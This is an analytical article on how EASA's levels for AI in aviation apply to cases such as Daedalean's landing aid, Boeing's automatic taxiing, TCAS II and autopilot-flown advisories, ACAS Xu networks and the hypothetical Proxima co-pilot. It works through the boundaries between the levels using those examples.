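Daedalean's work with EASA and the FAA also covered the possibility of connecting the system to an autopilot, though the test flights did not include this. EASA expects that the connection would raise the system "probably up to Level 2, or even higher". This is reasonable but hard to derive from the rule that excludes systems without machine learning. If the autopilot is conventional, the neural network does exactly what it did before, and only the autopilot, which the rule excludes, has a new function.

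The rule gives the level EASA expects only if the applicant looks first at the high-level task, which has changed from finding the runway to landing the aircraft, and counts everything that acts on the learned part's output. Otherwise, a manufacturer could put all the steering into conventional software and claim Level 1A for an aircraft that lands itself. EASA's discussion of the autopilot suggests that it would not accept this claim, but a manufacturer could still argue for it from the wording of the rule.

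The choice of high-level task can change the result even when the equipment stays the same. Applying EASA's rules to Daedalean's system gives these results:

| Equipment | High-level task, as described by the applicant | What the system does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display only | See where the runway is | Shows its position | 1A |
| Display only | Decide whether to continue the approach | Signals that the pilot should break off | 1B |
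| Display only | Check whether the guidance is good enough to show | Switches off its own output when it is too uncertain | 3B |
| Connected to an autopilot | Land the aircraft while the pilot watches | Guides the aircraft down | 2A |
| Connected to an autopilot | Land the aircraft when nobody can intervene | Guides the aircraft down | 3B |

The display is assigned 3B because the check of its own guidance is treated as a separate function. The system does switch off its output without human approval, but this check is internal and the pilot was never meant to supervise it. Choosing between seeing the runway and deciding whether to continue is more difficult, because pilots do both during an approach. An applicant who listed both would have to take the higher level, 1B.

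### Boeing's automatic taxi system

Boeing's experimental system drives an airliner between the gate and the runway. Boeing was still studying it under a partnership contract with EASA when Issue 02 came out. EASA then knew of no compelling Level 2 example outside research, so this case served more to test the guidance than to prepare for an approval.

Suppose the aircraft has just landed at Seattle-Tacoma, the airport in EASA's scenario. Ground control radios a taxi clearance, which is permission to follow certain taxiways to a certain point. The system listens for the flight's name, interprets the clearance and reads it back to the controller. It then plans and displays a route. The pilots confirm the route and activate the system, which controls thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detects obstacles, and the system stops for them, follows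 them or goes around them. If the controller changes the clearance on the way, the system adjusts the route. The pilots watch throughout and can take over at any time.

EASA lists the system at Level 2A. It can't be at Level 1, because it moves the aircraft rather than only giving advice. Its work with the pilots resembles cooperation more than collaboration, because its task is predefined and it does not renegotiate the division of tasks with them.

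The readback complicates the classification. Pilots repeat a clearance so that the controller can catch mistakes, and Boeing's system does this automatically, without waiting for the crew to approve it. The crew can correct the readback afterwards but cannot take back what the controller has already heard. The case as published in Issue 02 acknowledges that this gives the pilots only partial authority, which is characteristic of Level 2B, but still classifies the system as 2A because a system should have the level it "most closely aligns with", even if one or a few of its features belong to a higher level.

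This contradicts the general rule that the highest level counts. A system with nine functions at Level 1A and one at Level 3A most closely resembles a Level 1A system, but the general rule puts it at Level 3A. The general rule seems better, because the one Level 3A function may be the one that causes an accident. The rule also appears in EASA's guidance on classification, whereas the use cases are partial trials of whether that guidance is practical.

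Boeing could argue more convincingly that Level 2B also involves sharing awareness of the situation and reallocating tasks in real time, and that the taxi system does not reallocate tasks. The readback could also be a small step in taxiing to the gate, in which case judging it separately would be slicing. The answer then depends on whether talking to ground control is a high-level task of its own.

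There is a good case that the readback is a separate task. Pilots treat radio communication as a distinct job, and on a two-person flight deck one of them can handle the radio while the other moves the aircraft. Under EASA's rules, an applicant who split the work into its main tasks would get a level for each. Planning the route would be Level 1B, because the system proposes a route and the crew confirms it. Driving along the route and avoiding obstacles would be Level 2A. If partial authority is enough for Level 2B, the readback would be Level 2B, and so would the whole system.

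The published case instead describes the crew's high-level tasks as activating, monitoring and overriding the system. These tasks exist only because the system does. Someone who starts from them has already assumed that the machine drives and the pilot supervises, which nearly decides the classification as Level 2A. "Taxi the aircraft to the gate" is a better starting point because crews had to do it before anyone automated it.

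Boeing could also avoid the argument by changing the design. If a pilot had to press a button before the system transmitted each readback, the crew would have full authority over it and Level 2A would be easy to defend. The extra step would slightly increase the pilots' workload, which Boeing hopes the system will reduce.

### How the definitions changed from 2021 to 2026

EASA published Issue 01 of its guidance in December 2021, after a ten-week public consultation from April to June (EASA, 2021). This issue covered only Level 1, "assistance to human", and left Levels 2 and 3 for later. It already contained the visual landing case. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the consultation draft mentioned Daedalean several times as a source of some of EASA's insights. The landing system is therefore not a very independent test of the guidance, because the guidance drew partly on it.

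In 2023, the proposed version of Issue 02 extended the guidance to Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning applications. EASA explained that systems overseen by a human end user needed new guidance on human factors. In the final version, published in March 2024, EASA now called all of Level 2 "human-AI teaming" and divided it into 2A and 2B based on authority. EASA only outlined Level 3. For the time being, the only difference between 3A and 3B was whether an end user was present in the operation.

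EASA then began to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. According to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the draft is meant to prepare for requirements on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming". These are the subjects of Levels 1 and 2; Level 3 was still an outline. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, names the classification of AI as one of the draft's main topics.

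EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which covers Level 3, on 3 June 2026. At Level 3, the end user may be present remotely or not at all. The document also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. EASA (2026) described it as the last concept paper planned under its roadmap and invited comments until 12 August. EASA still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a September 2026 conference, so applicants can expect some of the definitions to change.

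A lay summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), sets out the new boundaries as a series of questions: whether a person interacts directly with the system, then who makes the decision, and finally how much authority the system has. The summary uses "human-AI teaming" for Level 2B alone, whereas in 2024 the phrase covered 2A as well. EASA's announcement now uses "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" for Level 2. In comparisons of documents from different years, a level's number and date are therefore more reliable than its name, which may have come to refer to a different level.

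The largest change is at the bottom of the scale, where EASA's conference paper (2026) lists a Level 0, "non-decisional information automation", for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user and without a link to decision-making. mefby gives the example of a system that processes sensor data but never communicates with anyone. The machine makes no decisions at Level 0 or Level 1, but at Level 1 an end user interacts directly with it.

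EASA's documents are inconsistent about where Level 0 came from. The conference paper attributes all four levels to the *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* of May 2023. But in Issue 02, published ten months after the roadmap, EASA said the roadmap had three general levels, and its table began at 1A. The conference paper probably describes the newer scheme under the older document's name. Among the concept papers, Proposed Issue 03 is the first to include Level 0. The proposed rules of November 2025 came between the two issues and may have used Level 0 earlier.

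Level 0 covers models that work in the background and make no decisions. Such models had no natural place in the 2024 table, which defined every level by what the system did for a person or how closely a person oversaw it. Level 1A was for systems that augmented a user's perception or thinking, and Level 3B was for systems that made decisions and took actions automatically.

The phrase "without link to decision-making" will need a careful definition, because little information is useful unless it affects some decision. Suppose a background model cleans up airspeed readings and another computer uses them to warn the pilot. The model has no direct contact with the pilot, but it is still linked to what the pilot decides. EASA presumably means no direct link, but passing information through a chain of computers can make almost any link indirect.

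Level 0 also gives applicants a new reason to split a system into parts, because doing so could now lower its level. In 2024, EASA worried that assessing small functions separately would raise the level. The neural network in Daedalean's system never interacts with the pilot directly. It passes its results to other software, which passes them to the display. A manufacturer could therefore present the network as a separate system at Level 0 and the display as conventional equipment with no AI level. The rule that a system takes the highest level among its functions would not prevent this, because it only compares functions within one system. EASA would have to insist that the network and the display belong to the same system, since the pilot uses them together to find the runway.

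## Where assistance becomes automatic action

Issue 02 gives two accounts of the boundary between Level 1 and Level 2. EASA's overview (section B.5) puts a system at Level 1 if the end user makes the decisions and implements all the actions. In the detailed guidance (section C.2.1.4), "support" likewise means that only the end user carries out the chosen action. But a note directly below allows some Level 1 systems to implement actions automatically, and calls this "not relevant to the AI Level classification".

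These passages suggest two different rules. Under an action rule, a system leaves Level 1 as soon as it carries something out. Under a decision rule, it leaves Level 1 only when it chooses something for the person. The rules agree about the assisted landing, where the pilot decides and flies, and about the watched landing, where the computer does both. They disagree when the person and the machine each do one of these jobs:

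| | The person acts | The machine acts |
|---|---|---|
| **The person decides** | The assisted landing: Level 1 under both rules | A radio that tunes itself once the pilot accepts a frequency: Level 1 by decision, Level 2 by action |
| **The machine decides** | A collision warning that the pilot has to obey: Level 2 by decision, Level 1 by action | The watched landing: Level 2 under both rules |

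### A radio frequency and a landing configuration

When a flight moves from one controller's airspace to the next, the controller reads out a new radio frequency. One of EASA's example systems listens to the controller, recognises the frequency and suggests it to the pilot, who accepts or corrects it. This could reduce workload, or help when the audio is poor. In one version the pilot then tunes the radio by hand, while in the other the accepted frequency goes into the aircraft's electronics automatically. EASA puts both versions at Level 1B, though it says they need different levels of assessment.

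EASA's other example is an assistant that supports automatic configuration for the approach. Before landing, an aircraft slows down and extends its flaps and landing gear in stages. EASA puts this assistant at Level 2A because it carries out a course of action automatically, "even when the decision is taken by the end user".

In both the second version of the radio system and the approach assistant, the machine acts after the pilot agrees. Both would be Level 2 under the action rule and Level 1 under the decision rule, so EASA has not applied either rule to both examples.

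The assurance level already covers severity, so using severity here as well would count it twice, even though it might explain the difference. A wrong frequency usually leads to a call to the wrong controller, whereas flaps that extend at too high a speed can be damaged.

A more promising explanation is that the learned part of the radio system only recognises speech, while a conventional radio does the tuning. However, this would reopen the loophole from Daedalean's landing display, in which a manufacturer keeps a system's level low by leaving all the action to conventional software.

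The best explanation is probably how much the pilot's approval leaves for the system to choose. Accepting 132.850 MHz leaves nothing, but when a pilot tells an assistant to configure the aircraft, the pilot has chosen only the result, and the system may still choose when to extend each stage of flap as the speed falls. Both examples then fit a rule based on decisions, as long as "decision" includes the smaller choices that an approval leaves open. EASA doesn't give this explanation, and its remark that the end user takes the decision counts slightly against it.

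The action rule can't be right if taken literally, because pilots implement very little by hand. For example, moving the flap lever in an airliner sends a command to motors that move the flaps. The rule would also put the radio system at Level 1 if the pilot retyped the frequency and at Level 2 if the pilot pressed "accept", although retyping mainly adds a chance of a typing mistake.

Still, retyping the digits forces the pilot to read them, whereas a pilot can press "accept" without reading anything. EASA lists complacency and over-reliance as risks of the radio system. Requiring a person to act is therefore a crude way to make sure they have decided.

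Proposed Issue 03 seems to favour the decision rule. According to mefby's summary, the human "still makes every call" at Level 1, while a Level 2 system can select and carry out actions automatically. An approach assistant that only carries out the pilot's decision does not fit neatly into either description.

### How TCAS II produces an order

Airliners have long carried TCAS II, the second version of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which chooses a manoeuvre that the pilot then flies. Since 2005, European rules have required it on civil turbine-engined aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5,700 kg.

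TCAS II contains no AI. Engineers wrote its logic as fixed rules, so EASA would not give it an AI level. This section applies the levels to it only to test how well EASA's definitions work on a system with a long service record.

TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses a series of replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and how fast that distance is shrinking. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time until the two aircraft are closest. For example, two jets 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots will be closest in about 8 ÷ 960 hours, or 30 seconds.

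If the time to closest approach becomes short, TCAS II issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If it falls further, typically to between 15 and 35 seconds depending on altitude, and the aircraft are likely to pass too close vertically, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory. A recorded voice tells the crew to climb, descend or level off, and the vertical speed display shows a green band to aim for. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio so that they do not send both crews the same way.

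TCAS II makes its prediction by extending the current flight path, and has no information about what the crew intends. An aircraft climbing fast towards its assigned altitude can therefore trigger an advisory about another aircraft just above that altitude, even if the climbing aircraft was about to level off. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that "level off" advisories made up 65% of the advisories in a European study.

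The pilot has very little time to respond. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of safety and performance requirements for flying these advisories by autopilot, gives the response that TCAS II expects:

| | First advisory | A later "increase" or "reverse" advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the manoeuvre starts | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Vertical acceleration | 0.25 g | 0.35 g |

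For an ordinary climb or descent, the pilot should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. This takes about 3 seconds from level flight at 0.25 g. With about 5 seconds for the pilot to react, the aircraft should reach the full rate about 8 seconds after the voice alert. Each extra second of delay reduces the height gained or lost by 25 feet.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS II issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev's crew and a descend advisory to the Boeing's crew. The Boeing's crew followed its advisory, while the Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

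The two advisories were compatible with each other, but not with the controller's instruction. In its account of the accident, OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, warns pilots that controllers do not know which advisories TCAS II is giving a crew. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), crews had no clear and shared procedure for this situation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, and national authorities then decided that TCAS II would take precedence over air traffic control.

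The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) says that pilots must follow resolution advisories immediately, even when they contradict the controller. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' international trade association, adds that crews must tell the controller about any advisory that takes them off their clearance, and return to their assigned level once the conflict is over. If an advisory requires a climb when the aircraft is already configured for landing, the crew should go around.

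Even a pilot with excellent judgement should follow a TCAS II advisory, because the other crew is flying one half of a coordinated manoeuvre and relying on this pilot to fly the other. A pilot who departs from the advisory may move in the same direction as the other aircraft, as happened at Überlingen. Some exceptions are built into TCAS II, which ends an advisory if, for instance, the aircraft's terrain or stall warning sounds.

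### How well pilots follow the advisories

Two analysts at EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, concluded that pilots often fly resolution advisories incorrectly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) compared aircraft movements with the details of each advisory, which transponders send to radar stations on the ground. The data covered 12 months in the busy core of European airspace, according to HindSight, EUROCONTROL's safety magazine.

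The reported rates differ widely:

| Advisories counted | Followed correctly | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| All, as the pilots' and controllers' federations reported them | 38% | 34% flown in the opposite direction |
| All, as Airbus reported them from the April 2021 edition | 58.7% | 29.8% too weak; 11.5% absent, excessive or opposite |
| "Climb" and "descend" only, from the same edition | 33.7% | 44.2% too weak; 22.1% flown incorrectly |

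The first row comes from *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by IFALPA and IFATCA. The difference between the first two rows is probably due mostly to the counting method, because Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method in February 2021. A compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without its method. But pilots did poorly on "climb" and "descend" advisories by either method. In its report on the study, FlightGlobal said that compliance with these never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted, and that about half of pilots failed to reach the required vertical speed despite a generous margin.

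These figures do not measure how much danger resulted. EUROCONTROL considers the study "not well placed" to determine whether incorrect responses reduced safety, but assumes that any of them might fail to prevent a collision.

*TCAS RA not followed* summarises a separate survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, in which EUROCONTROL and IATA found that pilots had not followed 15% of advisories. The main reason, given for 45% of these, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Those pilots decided not to follow the advisory, perhaps unwisely, since it is hard to judge another aircraft's height and intentions by eye.

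In most of the problems seen on radar, the pilot appears to accept the advice but carry it out badly, for example by starting to climb but climbing too slowly. This matters for the boundary between levels because automating the action could fix such errors without changing who decides.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Pilots once had to disconnect the autopilot to follow an advisory, then read an unfamiliar indicator and fly a precise manoeuvre. FlightGlobal reported that they often over-reacted. Airbus also looked for a way to avoid the delay. "You don't wait for the pilot to take avoiding action," its vice-president for training and flight operations told FlightGlobal when Airbus was studying an automatic response.

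AP/FD TCAS connects TCAS II to the autopilot and flight director. FlightGlobal reported that EASA had certified the function on the A380. A traffic advisory arms it, and a resolution advisory engages it. If the autopilot is on, the aircraft flies the manoeuvre by itself. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director's bars show the pilot how to follow the advisory. Once the conflict is over, the aircraft heads back towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute.

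The autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green band, which for a climb or descent is slightly faster than TCAS II requires. Airbus chose this margin after trials in which a needle at the edge of the band could mislead pilots. The extra speed helps the pilot see at a glance that the aircraft is complying.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking studied whether other manufacturers' aircraft could use the same idea. In simulations, three combinations of delay and acceleration reduced the collision rate in every scenario: up to 3 seconds with at least 0.15 g, up to 4 seconds with 0.20 g, or up to 5 seconds with 0.30 g. An autopilot that starts sooner can accelerate more gently, which passengers and controllers prefer. In a 2011 exercise in Toulouse, summarized in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, the automatic response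 cut the delay to no more than 4 seconds.

SESAR's requirements let the crew disengage the automatic response at any time during an advisory, but not block it beforehand. A crew that does not want to follow resolution advisories can switch TCAS II to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Switching modes is safer than leaving resolution advisories on and ignoring them, because the other aircraft might follow a manoeuvre that depends on both complying.

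Pilots seem willing to leave the manoeuvre to the autopilot. In Airbus's analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This is the manufacturer's own figure and measures acceptance, not how well the manoeuvres turned out. This autopilot function was much less common in older fleets. In September 2021, airlines were using it on 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

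### What happens if the pilot does nothing

If a pilot freezes during a hand-flown advisory, the aircraft stays on the collision course, whereas AP/FD TCAS flies the avoidance manoeuvre without the pilot as long as the autopilot is on. SESAR assumed that crews would refuse advisories equally often with or without the autopilot. It called this assumption conservative because refusing a hand-flown advisory requires no action, while refusing an automatic one requires the crew to disengage the automation.

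EASA's definitions would probably put the hand-flown version of TCAS at Level 1B, because it supports the pilot's choice of action. The autopilot version would be at Level 2A, because it acts automatically while the pilot monitors it and can override it. AI levels are static, so an aircraft with autopilot/flight director (AP/FD) TCAS would be at 2A even when its pilot was flying by hand.

These answers seem right, but the decision rule does not produce them. TCAS II selects the same manoeuvre in the same way in both versions, so it either decides in both or in neither. Only the action rule distinguishes the two versions, and it gave the wrong answer for the radio.

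Both cases can be classified by asking what happens if the pilot does nothing. The radio stays on its current frequency, so the system that suggests a new one is at Level 1. The hand-flown advisory also leads to no manoeuvre, but with AP/FD TCAS the aircraft climbs. This is the difference between level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the person must approve an action, and level 6, where the person can only veto it.

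The approach assistant does nothing until the pilot approves, but it may then carry out a series of steps and choose when to take each one. A workable boundary that covers this case would put a system at Level 2 if it can start an action without approval, or if it keeps making choices after a general approval. EASA has not stated the boundary this way, but it is consistent with EASA's examples, and an inspector could check it against the concept of operations.

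Leaving the autopilot on is too indirect to count as an Airbus crew's advance approval of the avoidance manoeuvre, though a manufacturer might argue that it does. Crews engage the autopilot to fly a route, usually hours before anyone knows there will be a conflict, and under SESAR's requirements they could not opt out of the automatic response without also giving up resolution advisories.

### Advice that the pilot must obey

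The hand-flown advisory passes this test as Level 1, but it is an odd kind of assistance because the pilot has five seconds to respond, sees only one recommended manoeuvre, and has a duty to fly it. EASA describes Level 1B as support for choosing among several possible courses of action. That description still fits, because a Level 1B system may present only some of the options and the pilot could in theory do something else. The end user also has "full" authority at Level 1B in the table of levels.

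Nothing in the aircraft stops a pilot from ignoring TCAS II. A pilot might know something that TCAS II does not take into account, such as that the aircraft is too badly damaged to climb.

But the rule adopted after Überlingen is meant to stop pilots from using this authority in ordinary cases. A crew that pauses to check whether the advisory is correct is already responding badly. The pilot's main job is to move the controls, which pilots in the radar study often did poorly.

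So the pilot is better able to catch errors in one of the two Level 1B systems than in the other. A pilot who receives a suggested frequency has also heard the controller, has time to compare the two, and can ask the controller to repeat it. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory often can't see the other aircraft and has no independent way of telling whether climbing is better than descending. If a learned model produced that advisory, its mistakes would affect the flight path almost as directly as if it were connected to the autopilot.

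It would be better to keep urgent warnings at their current level and not count the pilot as a safeguard against wrong advice. The existing limits on credit for crew actions already allow this, because no warning would alert the crew that the advice was wrong. Moving every urgent warning to Level 2 would be a mistake, because the pilot is still flying and the human-factors questions about monitoring an autopilot don't arise.

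### ACAS Xu and its neural networks

ACAS X, the newer family of collision avoidance systems, includes ACAS Xu, a version for larger uncrewed aircraft. It can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, which helps aircraft that climb slowly. A remote pilot can follow the advisory, or the aircraft can respond automatically. The case for responding automatically is stronger than in an airliner, because commands from the ground take time to arrive and the radio link may fail.

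ACAS X replaces most of TCAS II's hand-written rules with a calculation. Engineers model an encounter as a series of uncertain steps and assign penalties to outcomes, with a very large penalty for a near collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert. A computer then works backwards through the possible situations to find the expected penalty for each advisory in each one, and stores the results in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and generally picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

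The ACAS Xu table was too large for much of the onboard equipment. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of about a thousand. In simulations the network performed much like the table. But engineers can inspect the table's finite set of entries, whereas the network gives an answer for every possible combination of inputs, including those between the entries.

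Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Reluplex*, a paper named after their verification program. They examined a prototype of 45 small networks, each with 300 internal nodes. Each covered one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft would lose vertical separation. It took in the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading and both aircraft's speeds, and scored five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

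Each node in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the network is built from many pieces of simple linear arithmetic. The program takes a region of inputs, such as every situation where an intruder is close and approaching from the left, and searches it for a point where the network's output breaks a stated rule. If it proves that no such point exists, the rule holds for the whole region, which no number of test flights could establish.

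The results were mixed. The team proved, for instance, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The program found that another network violates a rule about which advisories may follow a weak left turn when the vertical separation is large. The search for a case where a network might advise a strong turn at large vertical separation timed out.

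The proofs cover a network's output at a single moment. They do not establish that an aircraft following a series of these outputs will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move, on sensor errors and on how quickly the aircraft responds. They also cover only the rules that someone wrote down. Even so, they are much stronger evidence about a learned model than good performance on test cases. They were feasible partly because the networks were small and had few inputs.

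The proofs are equally valid whether the output goes to a remote pilot's screen or straight to the flight controls. Under EASA's scheme, the networks would be at Level 1B if their output went to the screen. If it went straight to the controls, they would be at Level 2A if the remote pilot directed the aircraft closely and could always intervene, and higher if the pilot's oversight was weaker.

Whether a system has an AI level under Issue 02 also depends on the technique used to build it. A table computed in advance from a model has no level, even if it turns the aircraft without human approval, because it involves no machine learning. A network trained to copy that table has a level, although it is meant to give the same advice.

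## Sharing decisions between a pilot and an AI co-pilot

EASA divides Level 2 according to how an automatic system works with the pilot. At Level 2A they cooperate: the system does set tasks to help the pilot reach the pilot's own goal. At Level 2B they collaborate: they pursue a shared goal and can redistribute the work along the way. In Issue 02, EASA describes the differences as follows:

| | Cooperation (2A) | Collaboration (2B) |
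|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end user's own | Common to both |
| Situation awareness | Need not be shared | Shared |
| Division of tasks | Fixed in advance | Can change in real time |
| Communication | Feedback on decisions and actions; otherwise not essential | Essential |
| End user's authority | Full | Partial |

The choice between Levels 2A and 2B matters to a manufacturer because Level 2B is much more demanding. EASA expects a Level 2A system to be about as complex as a Level 1 system, but a Level 2B system has to assess the situation, propose alternatives, justify them and detect when the pilot is making a poor decision.

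### Shared goals and shared awareness

The difference in goals is the least useful of these differences to an assessor. A machine has only the purposes its designers gave it, so a manufacturer could describe almost any system as sharing the pilot's goal of a safe landing. An assessor can see the difference only when the pilot's plan is a poor way to reach that goal.

Suppose a pilot starts the descent late, so the aircraft will reach the runway too high and too fast. A Level 2A system that extends the flaps would keep extending them at the right speeds. EASA wants a Level 2B system to recognise the weak plan, propose a better one and give reasons. It might suggest a longer route that gives the aircraft time to lose height. The pilot can refuse, and the system then has to work with the pilot's choice.

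EASA acknowledges that an AI-based system has a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness, but keeps the term "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. A situation representation is a collection of data about the surroundings, the system and the end user that the system uses to predict what will happen next. An assessor can check which data it contains and how accurate the predictions are. It is harder to test whether the pilot's awareness matches the representation, because the assessor cannot inspect that awareness directly.

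EASA requires that the shared picture of the situation reflect the end user's, and that the system be able to change its own picture when the user asks. This could do harm if a designer took it literally. Suppose a controller clears a single-pilot flight to descend to 5,000 feet and the pilot hears 4,000. If the system recorded 5,000 but changed it to 4,000 at the pilot's request, the pilot would lose the only cross-check in the cockpit. If it refused every correction, the pilot couldn't fix its speech-recognition errors. A better design would keep both values, show the conflict and suggest asking the controller.

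### How tasks move between pilot and system

The allocation scheme, which covers every task that could go to either the pilot or the AI, is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. The allocation pattern, which is who has which task at a given moment, is predefined at Level 2A and dynamic at Level 2B.

In EASA's descent example, the system has the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot has attitude and trim, but a task can pass to the other party later. Four tasks and two parties give 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. The first row below is EASA's example, and the others illustrate how the pattern could change within the same scheme:

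| Situation | Throttle | Airbrakes | Attitude | Trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descent | System | System | Pilot | Pilot |
| The pilot has to deal with a sick passenger | System | System | System | System |
| The airspeed readings become unreliable | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |

Tasks divided between the pilot and the system still affect each other. If the pilot lowers the nose to descend faster, the aircraft speeds up, and the system has to reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes to hold the speed. If the system has no information about what the pilot intends, it might slow the aircraft when a controller has just asked the pilot to hurry. This is a good reason for the pilot and the system to share awareness even when each has its own tasks.

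But pilots can already divide a descent this way, flying by hand while an autothrottle, a conventional device that adjusts thrust, holds the selected speed. If a learned system did the autothrottle's job and the division of tasks never changed, it would fit Level 2A. EASA's example belongs at Level 2B only if tasks can move between the pilot and the system during the descent.

### Telling many modes from a dynamic allocation

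A manufacturer could list all 16 patterns, specify what triggers each one and call the allocation predefined, but in flight it might look just like a dynamic allocation. Asking whether the developers fixed the system's behaviour beforehand doesn't distinguish the two, because Issue 02 covers only models that stop learning before approval, and even the most flexible Level 2B system is predefined in that sense.

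A useful way to separate Level 2A from Level 2B is to ask what can start a change in how tasks are divided between the pilot and the system. EASA wants a Level 2B system to be able to "modify and/or to accept the modification of" the allocation pattern. Read broadly, this would include any function that a pilot can switch on and off, so even a simple learned autothrottle would be at Level 2B. The boundary makes more sense if changes count as predefined, and so as Level 2A, when only the pilot can start them or when they follow from conditions in the manual. A system that returns the throttle to the pilot whenever two airspeed sensors disagree would then be at Level 2A. A system that takes over the radio because it estimates that the pilot is overloaded, or that negotiates the change with the pilot, would be at Level 2B.

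An assessor could test whether task allocation is predefined or dynamic by giving trained pilots scenarios from the concept of operations, pausing at chosen moments and asking whether the pilot or the AI should have each task. If the pilots can work out the answer from the manual and the displays, the allocation is predefined in a way that is useful to them. If the answer depends on the system's estimate of the pilot's workload, or on a conversation, the allocation is dynamic.

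Pilots might also fail this test because a predefined system has too many confusing modes. The assessor would then have grounds for doubt, and EASA's rule is to favour the higher level when in doubt. That would be reasonable, since a system that confuses pilots about who is doing what needs the better communication that Level 2B requires.

A system may also have only some of the features EASA describes. One assistant might converse fluently but only extend the flaps, and its fluency alone shouldn't raise it to Level 2B. Another might take tasks from a busy pilot without telling them. It reallocates work like a Level 2B system but lacks the communication that EASA considers essential to collaboration. Classifying it as Level 2B would be safer, because the manufacturer would then have to add that communication.

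EASA does not always divide Level 2. Its 2026 conference paper describes a single level at which people and AI "cooperate or collaborate". The paper is a short overview with little room for subdivisions, but an applicant who read only it would not learn of the division.

### Proxima, an imaginary co-pilot

EASA's main example of Level 2B is Proxima, a virtual co-pilot that exists only on paper. The AI task force of EASA's Scientific Committee devised it to show what Level 2B might look like at its full potential. Proxima would support a single pilot in a large airliner with teamwork comparable to that of a two-person crew. EASA groups its tasks under four parts of a pilot's job:

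- flying, where it configures the aircraft automatically and can lower the landing gear;
- navigating, where it enters data into the flight management system;
- communicating, where it handles the radio;
- managing the aircraft's systems, where it identifies failures and deals with them.

Proxima would also monitor the pilot, using inputs that could include gaze, blink rate, facial expression, grip on the controls, sweat, and heart and brain activity. It would use these to estimate workload and fatigue, detect incapacitation and adjust how much support it gives. It would also compare its own information with what the displays show the pilot, and respond to any mismatch that affects a decision.

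EASA's scenario starts at about 10,000 feet, during the descent of a flight from Paris to Frankfurt. During the approach, the automatic flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to fly by hand until landing. Depending on what Proxima, the AI co-pilot, detects, it may interpret information for the pilot, start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or talk to the air traffic controller.

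The pilot could talk to Proxima in ordinary language, and each could question, correct or argue with the other. EASA's general guidance for Level 2B says a pilot could reallocate tasks, for example by telling the system to handle communication for the rest of the flight or asking it to do one check while the pilot is on the radio. EASA wants the system to tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs.

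An AI co-pilot that talks has to notice from the pilot's replies or actions when the pilot may have misunderstood it. It also has to stay quiet while the pilot is talking to someone else, unless its message is more urgent. EASA warns that people may expect too much of a machine because it sounds human. A restricted vocabulary with fixed phrases, like those used on the radio, would reduce misunderstandings but make the conversation less flexible.

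EASA puts Proxima at Level 2B for three reasons. First, it shares goals and tasks with the pilot. Second, it converses in natural language, and it makes decisions and takes actions that the pilot can oversee and override. Third, it has some authority, shares situation awareness, and can adjust strategies and the division of tasks in real time. Proxima fits the definition well because EASA designed it to illustrate the definition.

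The case is only a sketch, with no functional analysis or safety assessment after the classification. In the scenario, Proxima monitors the "still functioning" autopilot after the autopilot has been lost. The stated benefits include helping the pilot confirm a radio frequency when the audio is poor, which looks like text left over from the radio example. The example helps explain what EASA means by collaboration, but it provides no evidence that such a system would work.

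Pilot incapacitation is the hardest problem for the classification. A second human pilot can land the aircraft if the first collapses. If Proxima could do the same, it would act without the pilot's oversight, and its static AI level would rise to Level 3 for every flight. Otherwise, something else, such as a separate emergency landing system, would have to do this part of the second pilot's job. A Level 2B co-pilot therefore cannot replace a human co-pilot by itself.

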